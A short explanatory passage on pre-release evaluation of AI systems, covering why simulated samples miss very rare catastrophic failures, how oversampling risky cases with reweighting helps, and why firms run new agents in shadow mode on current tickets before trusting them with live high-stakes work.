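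Even samples as large as OpenAI's can miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. If evaluators know which cases are risky, they can include more of them and give each one less weight in the average.

Before a release, the only log shows how people used an earlier system. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, because users would then bring it new kinds of work. A firm that has never used an agent has no record of what its staff would delegate. It can begin by running the agent in shadow mode, which reveals its errors on current tickets before any of its changes take effect. For high-stakes work, Reynolds warns against skipping that step and learning from live use, because clients or customers could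 then be harmed before the firm knows whether the system is safe.
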